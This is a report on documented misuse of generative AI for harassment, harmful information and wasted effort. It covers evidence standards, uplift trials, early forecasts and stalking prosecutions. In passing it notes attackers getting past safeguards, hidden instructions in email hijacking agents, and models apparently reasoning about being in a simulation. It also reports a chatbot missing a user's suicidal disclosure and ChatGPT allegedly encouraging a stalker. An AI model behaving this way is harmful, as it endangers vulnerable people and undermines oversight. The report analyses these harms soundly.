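# Documented misuse of generative AI for harassment, harmful information and wasted resources

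## Three kinds of misuse and what counts as a documented case

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Most people encounter one as a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, which they use through conversation. Since 2019, researchers and commentators have warned that people would use these systems to harm others. Police, courts, companies and journalists have since recorded many instances of this.

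Misuse has a fairly narrow meaning in this field. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, a study by researchers at Google, define it as deliberate use of generative tools that may cause harm further down the line. Their definition leaves out accidents and malfunctions, such as a chatbot that makes up a fact in answer to an innocent question. It still covers a wide field, including bank fraud and election propaganda. Three kinds of misuse often take no more than one person with an ordinary account:

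- Harassing individuals, which means using a model to frighten, humiliate or impersonate a particular person. For example, a man makes fake nude images of a former partner and sends them to her colleagues.
- Seeking harmful information, which means asking a model for knowledge that would help the user injure people or destroy property. For example, someone planning an attack asks a chatbot about explosives.
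- Wasting other people's time, money or computing. For example, a stranger sends a volunteer programmer a long chatbot-written report of a security flaw that does not exist.

An incident can belong to more than one kind. A fake emergency call wastes police time, and it may also terrify the person whose door the police break down.

### Malicious and non-malicious misuse

Misuse is malicious when the user intends to harm someone, such as a stalker who has a chatbot write threats. In non-malicious misuse, the user only wants to save time or make money but burdens others in the process. Examples include a student who hands in a chatbot's essay and the people who flooded a science-fiction magazine with machine-written stories. This distinction goes back to a March 2023 essay, *The LLaMA is out of the bag*.

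The distinction depends on intent rather than on the law or the size of the damage. Some cases are hard to classify this way. A thief who runs models on a stranger's account may not wish the stranger harm, but taking the money is itself the harm. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, uses a different definition. Its *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025) describes malicious use as getting a system to produce harmful content, disclose sensitive information or follow instructions that go against its purpose and built-in protections. That definition suits an engineer who has to secure a product, but it fits wasted effort badly, because a chatbot that writes a polite, plausible but wrong report on request is doing roughly what its developer built it to do.

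Most wasted effort is probably non-malicious, because a model makes writing nearly effortless for the sender but does little to shorten the recipient's checking. Suppose a report takes one minute to generate and one hour to check. In four hours, a sender can create 240 hours of work, or six weeks for one full-time reviewer. If even one report in a hundred earns a reward, the sender has a motive other than malice. Someone who wants to exhaust a particular magazine or software project needs a grudge against it, and grudges are rarer than the wish for easy money. This conclusion rests on incentives and supporting examples, not on a count of cases.

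Developers also have few ways to prevent misuse that wastes people's effort. OpenAI can train ChatGPT to refuse requests for misinformation, but it has no way to stop students from generating essays, because a cheat's request looks the same as an honest one. Marchal and colleagues likewise found low-level misuse that was neither openly malicious nor a breach of the tools' terms of service. Hoaxes are the main exception among the cases of wasted effort, since their creators intend to deceive.

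### Safeguards, open-weight models and AI agents

Safeguards are what a developer does to stop harmful use. Before release, the developer can remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests. Once the model is in use, separate filters screen what people type and what the model returns, and monitoring identifies suspicious accounts for staff to ban. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, calls combining such measures "defence-in-depth", because if one layer fails, another may hold. Attackers can still get through. An earlier update in the same series, the International AI Safety Report (2025), put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts, and GAO concluded that no current generative system is immune to misuse. One difficulty is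 that a novelist, a mining student and a bomber can all ask the same question about explosives. Monitoring can also help the police, because a company may still have the conversation when they request it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, anyone can download and run. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that publishing the weights gives more people access and lets them alter the model and run it on their own machines, and that the developer cannot then withdraw it or monitor its use. A hospital may want this arrangement because patient data need never leave the building. But users can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Hosting sites can delete versions built for abuse, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere.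 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Misuse of open-weight models is hard to document because no company holds the logs, so the evidence has to come from a seized computer, a leaked chat or the user's own admission. Cases involving closed products are easier to establish and are probably overrepresented in the record.

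An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can take many steps without a person approving each one. The model only produces text, but the software around it treats some of that text as commands, such as opening a web page or publishing a post. The software carries out each command and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next one, until the task is finished or somebody stops it. Operators can restrict an agent, for instance by blocking it from posting online or requiring a person's approval for risky steps, but each restriction makes the agent less useful. Agents also make it harder to tell misuse from malfunction, because the owner may have given a harmless instruction and learned of the damage only later. The best evidence of the owner's intent is the text of those instructions.

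### What makes a case documented

A documented case has a date, a victim or a loss, and a source showing that someone used a generative model. This excludes laboratory demonstrations, which made up most of the attacks on AI systems themselves that Marchal and colleagues collected from media reports. It also excludes cases that rest only on a hunch that a message "sounds like AI", because people are poor judges of this. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants who had chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time.

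The sources that remain differ in strength, and five grades cover nearly all of them.

| Grade of evidence | What stands behind it | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Court finding or guilty plea | A judge or jury weighed the evidence, or the defendant admitted the offence | The court decides on guilt and may never examine what the model contributed |
| Official statement | Police, prosecutors or a public agency vouch for it, often after searching devices | Before a trial the defence has not answered, and officials may release only part of what they have |
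| Developer's own report | The company can read conversations on its own servers | The company chooses which cases to publish and sees little of what happened offline |
| Press report based on documents | Reporters obtained chat logs, emails or court papers | Whoever supplied the documents may have picked them, and quiet harms attract few reporters |
| Untested allegation | One side's word, as in a civil complaint or a victim's post | It may well be true, but nobody independent has checked it |

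The order is a rule of thumb, since a newspaper report based on the whole chat log can give more detail about a model's part in a crime than a one-page guilty plea. Each grade applies to a claim, not to a whole incident. For example, a guilty plea may establish that a man stalked a woman, while the only evidence of how he used a chatbot is a reporter's account of his messages.

Developers' reports need particular care because much of the evidence depends on them. In *The PPOu Framework*, which presents a method for judging how likely a given misuse is, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out that no outside party had verified whether AI companies would catch a particular misuse. They add that one can often learn little from a single output without knowing where it went and whom it reached.

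Some cases never become public because victims of fraud and abuse often keep quiet from embarrassment or fear of further harm, and careful offenders avoid notice. Incident databases, which gather reported cases, miss these cases too. Goldstein and Sastry warn that collecting more cases may even worsen the bias if the hidden ones differ from the public ones. Surveys can reach some of the people whom case lists miss. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Well-documented cases are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens and of how it works, but weak evidence of how often it happens.

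### Use, uplift and harm

Every case raises three questions: did somebody use a generative model, did the model add anything, and did harm follow? A headline that an attacker "used ChatGPT" covers only the first, but many readers will assume the answer to all three is yes.

Goldstein and Sastry ask similar questions in a different order, because they want to assess a system before as well as after its release. They ask whether the system can do the harmful thing, how well it does it compared with the alternatives, and whether people use it that way in practice. In a past case, the use is already on record, but the comparison with the alternatives is usually missing.

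That comparison measures uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with what was already available, such as a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues built their framework around the same idea, which they call "marginal risk", and found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined had not made the full comparison. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of a June 2023 preprint that described how students at MIT had got a chatbot to suggest possible pandemic pathogens. Policymakers and the press took notice, but the exercise had not tested whether the students could have done as well with Google.

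Two trials published in February 2026 did include a comparison group, and their results look contradictory at first. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading chatbots of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. In the chatbot group 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within chance. The chatbot group tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a later pooled analysis put the likely benefit at about 1.4 times, with a range that included no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

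Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, set written and computer-based problems instead. With chatbots, novices were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Only 57 people took part, but an effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The trials' results probably differ because the chatbots of 2025 were much better at providing answers than at giving people hands-on skill. Whether AI gives uplift therefore depends on the task, the person and what other help was available.

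Assessments of how much risk AI adds also depend on their date. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools. Two years later Bengio and colleagues reported that an AI system in a major competition had found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted. The two biology trials tested models that are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better.

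For harassment and wasted effort, uplift usually means speed, volume, realism, or not needing a skill, rather than knowledge. Long before generative models existed, people could use image-editing software to put a real person's face on a nude body, but doing it convincingly took practice. Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk of such images as considerable, because once someone has adapted a model to make them, a non-expert can produce them of a specific person.

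A single incident has no comparison group, so we can only estimate how much the model added to what the person could have done without it. The useful evidence is what the person already knew or owned, what an ordinary search would have returned, and whether the person acted on the model's answer.

In a hypothetical case, a man asks a chatbot which garden-centre product would kill his neighbour's hedge, and pours it on the roots that night. The hedge dies, and the exchange on his phone shows that he used a model. But the chatbot added nothing, because the label on the bottle gives the same information and a receipt shows that he bought the bottle two days before he asked. Later, the same man has the chatbot write 300 complaints about the neighbour, each in a different voice, and sends them to the council over a weekend. He could have written any one of them himself, but he would hardly have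 written 300. That difference is uplift, even though the chatbot taught him nothing.

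## Forecasts made between 2019 and 2023 and the first reports that followed

A forecaster can correctly predict that people will use a model for abuse but overestimate the harm that results. Scoring a forecast also requires a deadline and a description of what would count as correct, and most early warnings about generative AI lacked at least one of these.

### GPT-2 and the warning of 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue almost any passage for about a page. It produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but often did badly on technical ones. It sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating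 people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). OpenAI therefore withheld the full model and published a version that, according to MIT Technology Review, was 8% of the size.

Impersonation and automated abuse are harassment when they target a particular person. OpenAI did not say when it expected either of them, or how many incidents would confirm its fears, so nothing could have proved the warning wrong. But when it published a half-size version in August 2019, OpenAI wrote that malicious use of that version could change its plan to release the full model a few months later, which gave the warning a rough deadline.

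OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's technical report on the project, describes how staff watched public discussion spaces for early signs that people were developing harmful tools. They found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody writing the code. One likely reason is that GPT-2 could not produce convincing messages in bulk without a person checking its output. This monitoring would probably have caught a spammer who asked a forum for help, but it had little chance of catching a man who used GPT-2 to write nasty messages to a former colleague. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

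Experiments in the same months suggested that GPT-2 was good enough for some of these uses. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had first selected some of GPT-2's articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and anarchism. OpenAI also spoke with more than five groups that had built their own copies of the model. The warning was right about what such a model could do, but by the end of 2019 nobody had caught anyone misusing one in these ways.

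### The first cases

Automated abuse of the kind OpenAI had described appeared more than three years later, in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, took an open-weight language model called GPT-J and trained it further on several years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, a forum notorious for racist abuse. He then let bots running the model post on the board without telling its users. By his own count, they posted about 15,000 times in 24 hours. Kilcher released the model as GPT-4chan on the hosting site Hugging Face, which soon blocked downloads. He treated the project as a prank, but many AI researchers publicly condemned it. Kilcher published a video about the project, so the use is not in doubt, but the harm is much harder to establish because the bots added abuse to a board that already had plenty and did not target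 anyone in particular.

In early December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free, temporarily banned answers written with it. The site said ChatGPT's answers were too rarely correct and were substantially harmful to people looking for correct ones. Volunteers who knew the subject had to waste effort reading each fluent answer closely to find the mistakes.

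Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a persistent critic of large language models, saw this as the start of something much bigger. His *AI's Jurassic Park moment* (2022) said that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation", but did not say when or how much misinformation would count. He reasoned that Russian propagandists had spent more than a million dollars a month on fake accounts and the people to run them in 2016, whereas anyone could now buy a custom language model outright for less than $500,000. He also granted that most programmers meant no harm and might stop if the site asked them to, but he did not expect propagandists to do the same. Stack Overflow is therefore good evidence that chatbots can flood a site with bad answers, but an odd choice as the first sign of a wave of deliberate lies.

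In January 2023, 4chan users made clips of celebrities appearing to say racist and violent things. They used a tool from the start-up ElevenLabs that could copy a person's voice from a short recording. In one clip, an imitation of the actor Emma Watson read from *Mein Kampf*. At the end of the month, the company acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases and began to restrict voice cloning to paying users, whom it could trace more easily. This is the earliest case here that had identifiable victims and fits two items on OpenAI's list, impersonation and faked abusive content. It came almost four years after OpenAI's warning and involved a different technology from the one the warning was about.

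The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions on 20 February 2023. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had received about 500 machine-written stories and about 700 human-written ones that month. *Clarkesworld* pays its authors by the word, and Clarke blamed people who promoted ChatGPT online as a way to make easy money. The machine-written stories were poor and unlikely to be published, but somebody had to open each one. The closure also prevented writers who had done their own work from submitting.

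None of the forecasters had predicted when anything like this would happen. OpenAI had listed spam, but it meant spam from people trying to deceive, not from amateurs hoping to sell a story.

### A death publicly linked to a chatbot

Marcus's second forecast is easier to score. He wrote it in August 2022, and *Wired* published it that December in a collection of predictions for the coming year. He later summarized it as predicting that 2023 would bring the first chatbot-related death, perhaps by suicide. He added that causality would be hard to prove. The deadline was therefore 31 December 2023, and counting the forecast as correct requires a public report linking a death to a chatbot, but not proof that the chatbot caused it.

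That report came in late March 2023. A Belgian man, whom the press called Pierre, had died by suicide after weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot named Eliza. Marcus described the case in a post in April. The man's widow and a psychiatrist or psychologist both held the chatbot partly responsible, and the widow said she was convinced he would still be alive without it. Mathieu Michel, the Belgian secretary of state for digitalisation, called the case "a serious precedent". Some headline writers blamed ChatGPT, but Eliza ran on GPT-J, the open-weight model Kilcher had adapted for his bots.

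Marcus did not claim that the chatbot was wholly responsible, since the man was already vulnerable. He based his criticism on the published final exchange, in which the man disclosed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot did not urge him to get help. Marcus thought any competent professional would have done so. One reader asked what the chatbot had done that Goethe had not, since people have also blamed novels for suicides, most famously *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. Marcus had given part of an answer in his post, citing the intimacy that people develop with chatbots and the scale on which companies were deploying them. Unlike a novel, a chatbot also replies to what the reader tells it. That makes influence more plausible, but it does not show what would have happened to this man without Eliza.

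The forecast came true nine months before its deadline. Marcus was judging his own prediction, but others treated the case in the same way. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, written by critics of the AI industry, notes that their book also discusses the man's death. However, the forecast was easy to meet, because a single family's belief was enough. The case was also not misuse as Marchal and colleagues define it, because nobody set out to hurt the man and he was not trying to obtain anything harmful. Eliza failed while he was using it much as its makers intended.

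In the same post, Marcus expected more incidents, "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands", this time without a deadline. By the time he returned to the subject in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, OpenAI faced at least eight wrongful-death lawsuits. Those suits are allegations until a court rules on them, but they show that the Belgian report was not the only one of its kind.

### The March 2023 test

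Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, expected less trouble. Meta had announced LLaMA, a language model intended only for researchers, in late February 2023, and someone leaked it about a week later. Many experts feared an explosion of scams and disinformation now that anyone could run such a model privately. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that people had been able to download slightly weaker models, including GPT-J, for years, and that they knew of no documented malicious use in that time "except for a research study". They proposed that people rethink the risk if reports of malicious misuse stayed "conspicuously absent in the next few months".

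Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with Marcus that propagandists would spread many more lies if lies became cheaper to produce. They thought lies were already so cheap that a further drop in cost would change little. They suggested that spam might work the same way, because a spammer's real problem is finding the few people who will fall for the scam. They cited a paper by Cormac Herley, which argued that Nigerian scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible recipients answer. Jenna Burrell, who had done years of field research, objected that the scammers' stories had in fact grown more plausible over time. Narayanan and Kapoor added her objection to their essay and called it a compelling reason not to rely on Herley's paper, which had been their best example, though their general point does not depend on it.

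The argument also applies less well to harassment. A stalker already knows whom he wants to frighten. His limits are effort, skill and perhaps nerve, and a model can help with at least the first two. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about propaganda and spam, that would give little reason to expect harassment to stay rare.

The result of the essay's test depends on what the test covered. If any generative model counts, the prediction was already wrong when it was made, because 4chan users had cloned celebrities' voices in January. In April 2023 journalists also reported on a person who sold fake emergency calls made with a synthetic voice. But the essay was about text, and evidence of malicious uses of generated text remained limited through the summer of 2023. Criminals experimented with ChatGPT to write malicious software, which was acknowledged in an update to the essay, and some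 later advertised their own chatbots for fraud, but few cases had a named victim. GPT-4chan is a possible exception, depending on what "malicious" means. Kilcher certainly meant his bots to post abuse, though he seems to have been more interested in attracting an audience than in harming anyone.

For text alone, the authors got roughly the result they expected for a while, though they never defined the period their forecast covered. Marchal and colleagues' long collection of media reports from 2023 and early 2024 shows that reports of misuse were no longer conspicuously absent by the end of that period.

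### Misuse that nobody reports

The sociologist Matthew Salganik, a colleague of theirs at Princeton, questioned whether an absence of reports showed much, in an exchange published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Biologists who count wildlife give extra weight to each sighting of a species that is hard to spot. Salganik suggested that malicious use may similarly be harder to see than students cheating on homework or people spamming magazines. One reader objected that the test ignored large operations that nobody detects, which he thought would be most of them.

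If one malicious use in ten becomes public, each independently of the others, and 50 have taken place, the chance that none has come to light is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An absence of reports would then be strong evidence against there having been 50. If only ten have taken place, the chance is 35%, and an absence of reports is weak evidence. If just one use in a hundred becomes public, there is a 60% chance that even 50 uses would all stay hidden. An absence of reports can therefore rule out widespread misuse much more easily than it can rule out a few dozen cases of stalking.

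The authors considered the objection possible in theory but implausible. They replied that software for recognising machine-written text is unreliable on any one message but works much better on many messages together. Somebody could try to evade the software, but by then it might be cheaper to write the text by hand.

The point about aggregates holds when the volume of machine-written posts is large. A detector might flag 95% of machine-written posts and wrongly flag 5% of human ones. On a forum where a tenth of the posts come from machines, it would flag 14% of all posts. The forum's staff expect about 5%, so the excess would show them that machines are posting in bulk, even though no single flag proves anything. But if only one post in a thousand came from a machine, the detector would flag 5.09%, and nobody would notice the difference. Detectors can also lose accuracy when someone retrains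 the model, as Kilcher did with GPT-J. OpenAI had found this loss of accuracy with GPT-2 in 2019.

The reply also depends on someone holding all the messages and being able to run a detector over them, which is true of a social network but not of a threat sent to one woman's phone. She knows that someone is threatening her but may never learn that a chatbot wrote the words. When a person asks a chatbot about explosives, there is no victim unless he acts, and until then only the developer's logs would show the request. Wasted effort is easier to notice, because the people whose time it takes can see the material accumulating. This probably explains much of the early record. Stack Overflow and *Clarkesworld* noticed the problem within days, and both had good reason to announce it.

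So the objection largely holds for harassment and harmful information, while the reply largely holds for mass propaganda, the authors' main subject.

### Expectations for Auto-GPT

The next round of forecasts concerned AI agents. In the spring of 2023 the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into a simple agent. The program had GPT-4 break the user's goal into an ordered list of tasks and revise the list as it went. It also kept separate notes to make up for the model's short memory. Auto-GPT quickly became the most popular project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

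Someone soon set up a copy called ChaosGPT and told it to cause chaos and destroy humanity. It failed, but it alarmed Seth Herd, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), published that April, Herd warned that his head was spinning and that he was unsure of his predictions. He expected the internet to be full of bots "within a year", built on language models and able to think things up and do them. He also expected that anyone would be able to launch an agent, whether to manage their social media or to try to destroy humanity, and that these agents would become more capable with every improvement in the models.

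By April 2024 this had not happened in any obvious way, though Herd had not said how many bots would make an internet "full". He later reviewed his own post and wrote that progress had been a bit slower than he expected, for two main reasons. Language models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had assumed, until developers trained them specifically for it. Agents had trouble reading web pages as raw code, so they made little headway online until models could look at the page as an image. Developers had also been more enthusiastic about improving models than about improving agents. Herd's forecast was wrong about the date, but its direction has held up much better. He still expected agents to matter a great deal, and by the time of his review most of the people building them agreed.

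Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was more cautious about the near future. In April 2023 he judged that Auto-GPT had so far achieved essentially nothing. It strayed from its task, went round in loops and left jobs half done. He correctly expected it to stay severely limited in the short term, with no string of major incidents or successes. He also expected some foolish owners to lose steadily larger amounts of money through their agents, and thought anyone who let an agent read their email would probably regret it. A stranger could hide instructions in a message, and the agent might follow them as if they came from its owner. Mowshowitz gave hardly any dates, for which he apologised, so most of these predictions cannot be scored.

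His one firm prediction was that by the end of 2023 people would have released agents on the internet that no one could control or shut down. No report from that year clearly fits. Auto-GPT depended on OpenAI's servers for every step, so OpenAI could stop a copy by closing the account behind it.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thought it was good that people were building agents so early. He argued that somebody was bound to do it eventually, and that it was better to see weak agents fail harmlessly than to have no experience with agents until they were powerful. That argument only works if people notice the early failures and learn from them, which is harder when cases go unreported.

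### The Metaculus question

Metaculus is a website that scores people's probability forecasts once the outcome is known. On 14 May 2023 it opened *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported to have…* (2023), which asked for the date of the first report that someone had used such a system to do "significant real-world harm". Forty-three people took part before forecasting closed on 10 June. Their median date was 5 May 2024. They put a quarter of the probability before 30 November 2023, another quarter after 13 January 2025, and 4.3% after 30 December 2026.

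The question covers only reported harm, which avoids Salganik's objection but leaves out harm that nobody discovers. The answer then depends on three parts of the wording. The system has to be "like Auto-GPT", so a person chatting with ChatGPT does not count. Someone has to have used the system to do the harm, which on a strict reading excludes accidents. The harm also has to be "significant", which people can interpret in very different ways.

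Two candidates come from outside the forecasting literature. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler has analysed three disclosures of unintended agent failures on real systems. In two of them, from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, the models appeared to have reasoned about whether they were in a simulation. The table lists these alongside ChaosGPT and the published attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer.

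| Candidate | Is the system like Auto-GPT? | Did someone use it to do harm? | Was the harm significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT, April 2023 | Yes, it was a copy of Auto-GPT | Its owner tried, but it did none | No |
| Extortion with Claude Code, reported August 2025 | Yes, a language model working through tools | Yes, for money | Very probably, with 17 or more organisations affected |
| Attack on Scott Shambaugh, February 2026 | Yes | It depends on what the owner had told the agent to do | Arguable, as it concerned one person's reputation |
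| Failures analysed by Lowenstein Sandler | Yes | Not on a strict reading, as nobody intended them | It depends on what the affected systems lost |

The extortion case fits best. The criminal directed Claude Code closely, whereas Auto-GPT was supposed to run by itself, but the question only requires that somebody used the system. In November 2025, three months after Anthropic's report, Metaculus still listed the question as waiting to be resolved, with a scheduled date of 1 January 2027. An administrator may also prefer an earlier event, though two related questions about events before 2025 provide some evidence against a much earlier one. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs…* (2023) drew 132 forecasters, and dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), two users of the site, had asked about a disaster in which AI damaged infrastructure. Both resolved "No", but they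 required more serious harm, so a smaller harm could still have occurred. Their final probabilities, at or below 1%, don't show foresight, because forecasters could keep updating until the outcome was nearly certain.

The question about Auto-GPT did not allow such late corrections, so it is a fairer test of what people expected in the spring of 2023. A companion question, Metaculus' *When will agentized-LLMs first cause harm?* (2023), had nearly the same median, 11 May 2024. If the extortion case counts, the first report came almost 16 months after the main question's median. Forecasters had given about a 21% chance to the period it fell in, 13 January 2025 to 30 December 2026. Like Herd, they were too early, but an outcome with a 21% chance is not very surprising, and a single question cannot show that they were overconfident.

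## Stalkers who used chatbots to impersonate victims or to feed an obsession

OpenAI's 2019 list of likely misuses included impersonating people online. In March 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to the absence of reports of malicious use. By that September, a man in Massachusetts was using chatbots to impersonate people online, but his case only became public when federal agents arrested him a year later.

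Other stalkers have confided in a chatbot, and in some cases the stalker or his victim says that it encouraged him. Encouragement is harder to prove than impersonation, because it happens in a private conversation, often with a man who was already fixated. When a chatbot impersonates a victim, strangers can talk to it and investigators can read how the stalker set it up.

### How James Florence used chatbots

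James Florence Jr., of Plymouth, Massachusetts, had worked in information technology for ten years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. His main victim was a university professor he knew through a mutual friend. According to the Plymouth Independent's *Plymouth man allegedly cyberstalked professor online for years*, he went to parties at her house between 2015 and 2017, and investigators believe he photographed her and her underwear there.

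Florence admitted the following acts in the Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025). The last column is a judgement based on the dates and the type of act.

| When | What he did to the professor | Did he use a generative model? |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | Posted an advertisement for casual sex on Craigslist as if she had written it | No |
| By 2020 | Sent her photos of her underwear from fake Twitter accounts, until she deleted her own account | No |
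| By February 2023 | Posted fake nude collages on a site for shaming women, with her address, phone number and driving licence | Possibly, for some images |
| May 2023 | Published more of her personal details, including passwords | Nothing suggests it |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | Ran at least seven Reddit accounts in her name | Possibly, for some images |
| September 2023 to July 2024 | Built at least three chatbots that posed as her | Yes |

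Florence built the chatbots on CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, two websites where users write a description of a character and a model uses it to answer visitors in that character's voice. According to 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform to Dox and Harass*, he supplied the professor's date of birth, home address, job, hobbies and usual clothes, along with her husband's name and the date of her mother's death. If a visitor asked where she lived, the chatbot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

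None of this required his technical background. CrushOn.ai, which ran partly on an altered version of Meta's open-weight Llama, advertised conversations with "no filter" but banned characters based on real people, including people the user knew personally. Such a ban does little unless someone checks whether characters are based on real people, and a chatbot that gives out a street address should have been fairly easy to spot.

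### Which harm came from the chatbots

Most of the harm came from ordinary stalking. According to the FBI's affidavit, as reported by 404 Media, Florence posted 128 images to a forum a total of 687 times in just over a year. He did not use the chatbots for these posts. He made fake nudes with Photoshop and with "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress a person in a photograph, and the total does not separate the two. He had been making such fakes since at least 2011, long before Grok and similar tools could produce them in seconds.

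Strangers had also begun contacting the professor before the chatbots existed. Prosecutors say the posts on the shaming site led to threats to send the fake images to her colleagues and students. Between January 2023 and August 2024, she and her husband received about 60 messages and calls that harassed her or told her about new accounts.

The harm most likely to have come from the chatbots happened at the professor's home. According to The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025), the invitation to "come over" led strangers to pull into her driveway and park outside. But her address had been on the shaming site for about seven months before the first chatbot was made, so some of these men may have found it there.

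The chatbots were probably no more convincing than what Florence had done by hand. Visitors to JanitorAI know they are talking to software, whereas a man who read the Craigslist advertisement in 2017 had no reason to doubt that a real woman had written it. In 2012 Florence had also put another victim's address and phone number on a fake Facebook account, and she endured persistent sexual harassment as a result. The chatbots added volume and convenience, because they could talk to any number of strangers at any hour, in a victim's name and with details of her life, while Florence did something else.

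The professor and her husband installed cameras and hung sleigh bells on the inside door handles so they would hear an intruder. She began to carry pepper spray and knives. They were responding to the whole campaign, and nobody can tell how much of her fear the chatbots caused.

The FBI caught Florence mostly by ordinary means. Its analysts traced a vulgar Twitter account to a Google email address, found the recovery phone number for that address, and learned from AT&T that the number was his. Agents arrested him in September 2024. He pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one count of possessing child sexual abuse material.

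On 23 July 2025, Judge Richard Stearns sentenced Florence to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release, according to the Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). Prosecutors counted 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms and more than a dozen victims, going back to 2008. The possession charge carried up to 20 years and each cyberstalking count up to five, according to the Department of Justice's *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign*, so the sentence doesn't show how seriously the court took his use of chatbots. As of December 2026, he still has most of it to serve.

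The Guardian described this as the first known case in which prosecutors charged a stalker with using a chatbot to impersonate his victim. The existing offence of cyberstalking covered what he did, so prosecutors did not need a new law.

### What Brett Dadig said ChatGPT told him

On 2 December 2025 a federal grand jury indicted Brett Michael Dadig, a 31-year-old from Whitehall, near Pittsburgh, for stalking and threatening more than ten women, many of whom he targeted at gyms and workplaces, according to FindLaw's *DOJ Indicts Violent Stalker Allegedly Encouraged by ChatGPT*. Dadig wanted to become an influencer and find a wife. He posted about breaking his victims' jaws, strangling people and burning down gyms. He violated protection orders obtained by two women in Pittsburgh. When gyms banned him or someone reported him to the police, he moved to another city and carried on, according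 to the Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged*.

Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and his "best friend". Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* reports that prosecutors alleged it had encouraged him to continue his threatening podcast despite the "haters", and to visit more gyms to find women. But Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* makes clear that the prosecutors were relaying Dadig's own claim. He had reasons to exaggerate, since a would-be influencer benefits from seeming to have support and a stalker may prefer to think that somebody approved.

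Even if Dadig reported the chatbot's advice accurately, whether it was harmful depends on what he had typed. Joining a gym and ignoring rude comments online is ordinary advice for a lonely man, but if he had just described following women from gym to gym, telling him to keep going would be a serious failure of OpenAI's safeguards. The conversations would show what he typed, but the public has only his account.

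Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts on 19 March 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking* (2026). The indictment had 14 counts, so his maximum sentence fell from 70 years to 55, though federal guidelines recommend only 41 to 51 months. TribLive reported that his lawyer, Christopher Capozzi, told the court Dadig had bipolar disorder and had been in hospital in Florida three times the previous autumn. Judge Marilyn Horan set sentencing for 9 July 2026. The plea, which is the last confirmed step in the case, does not establish whether ChatGPT encouraged him, and prosecutors charged only Dadig.

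### Doe v. OpenAI

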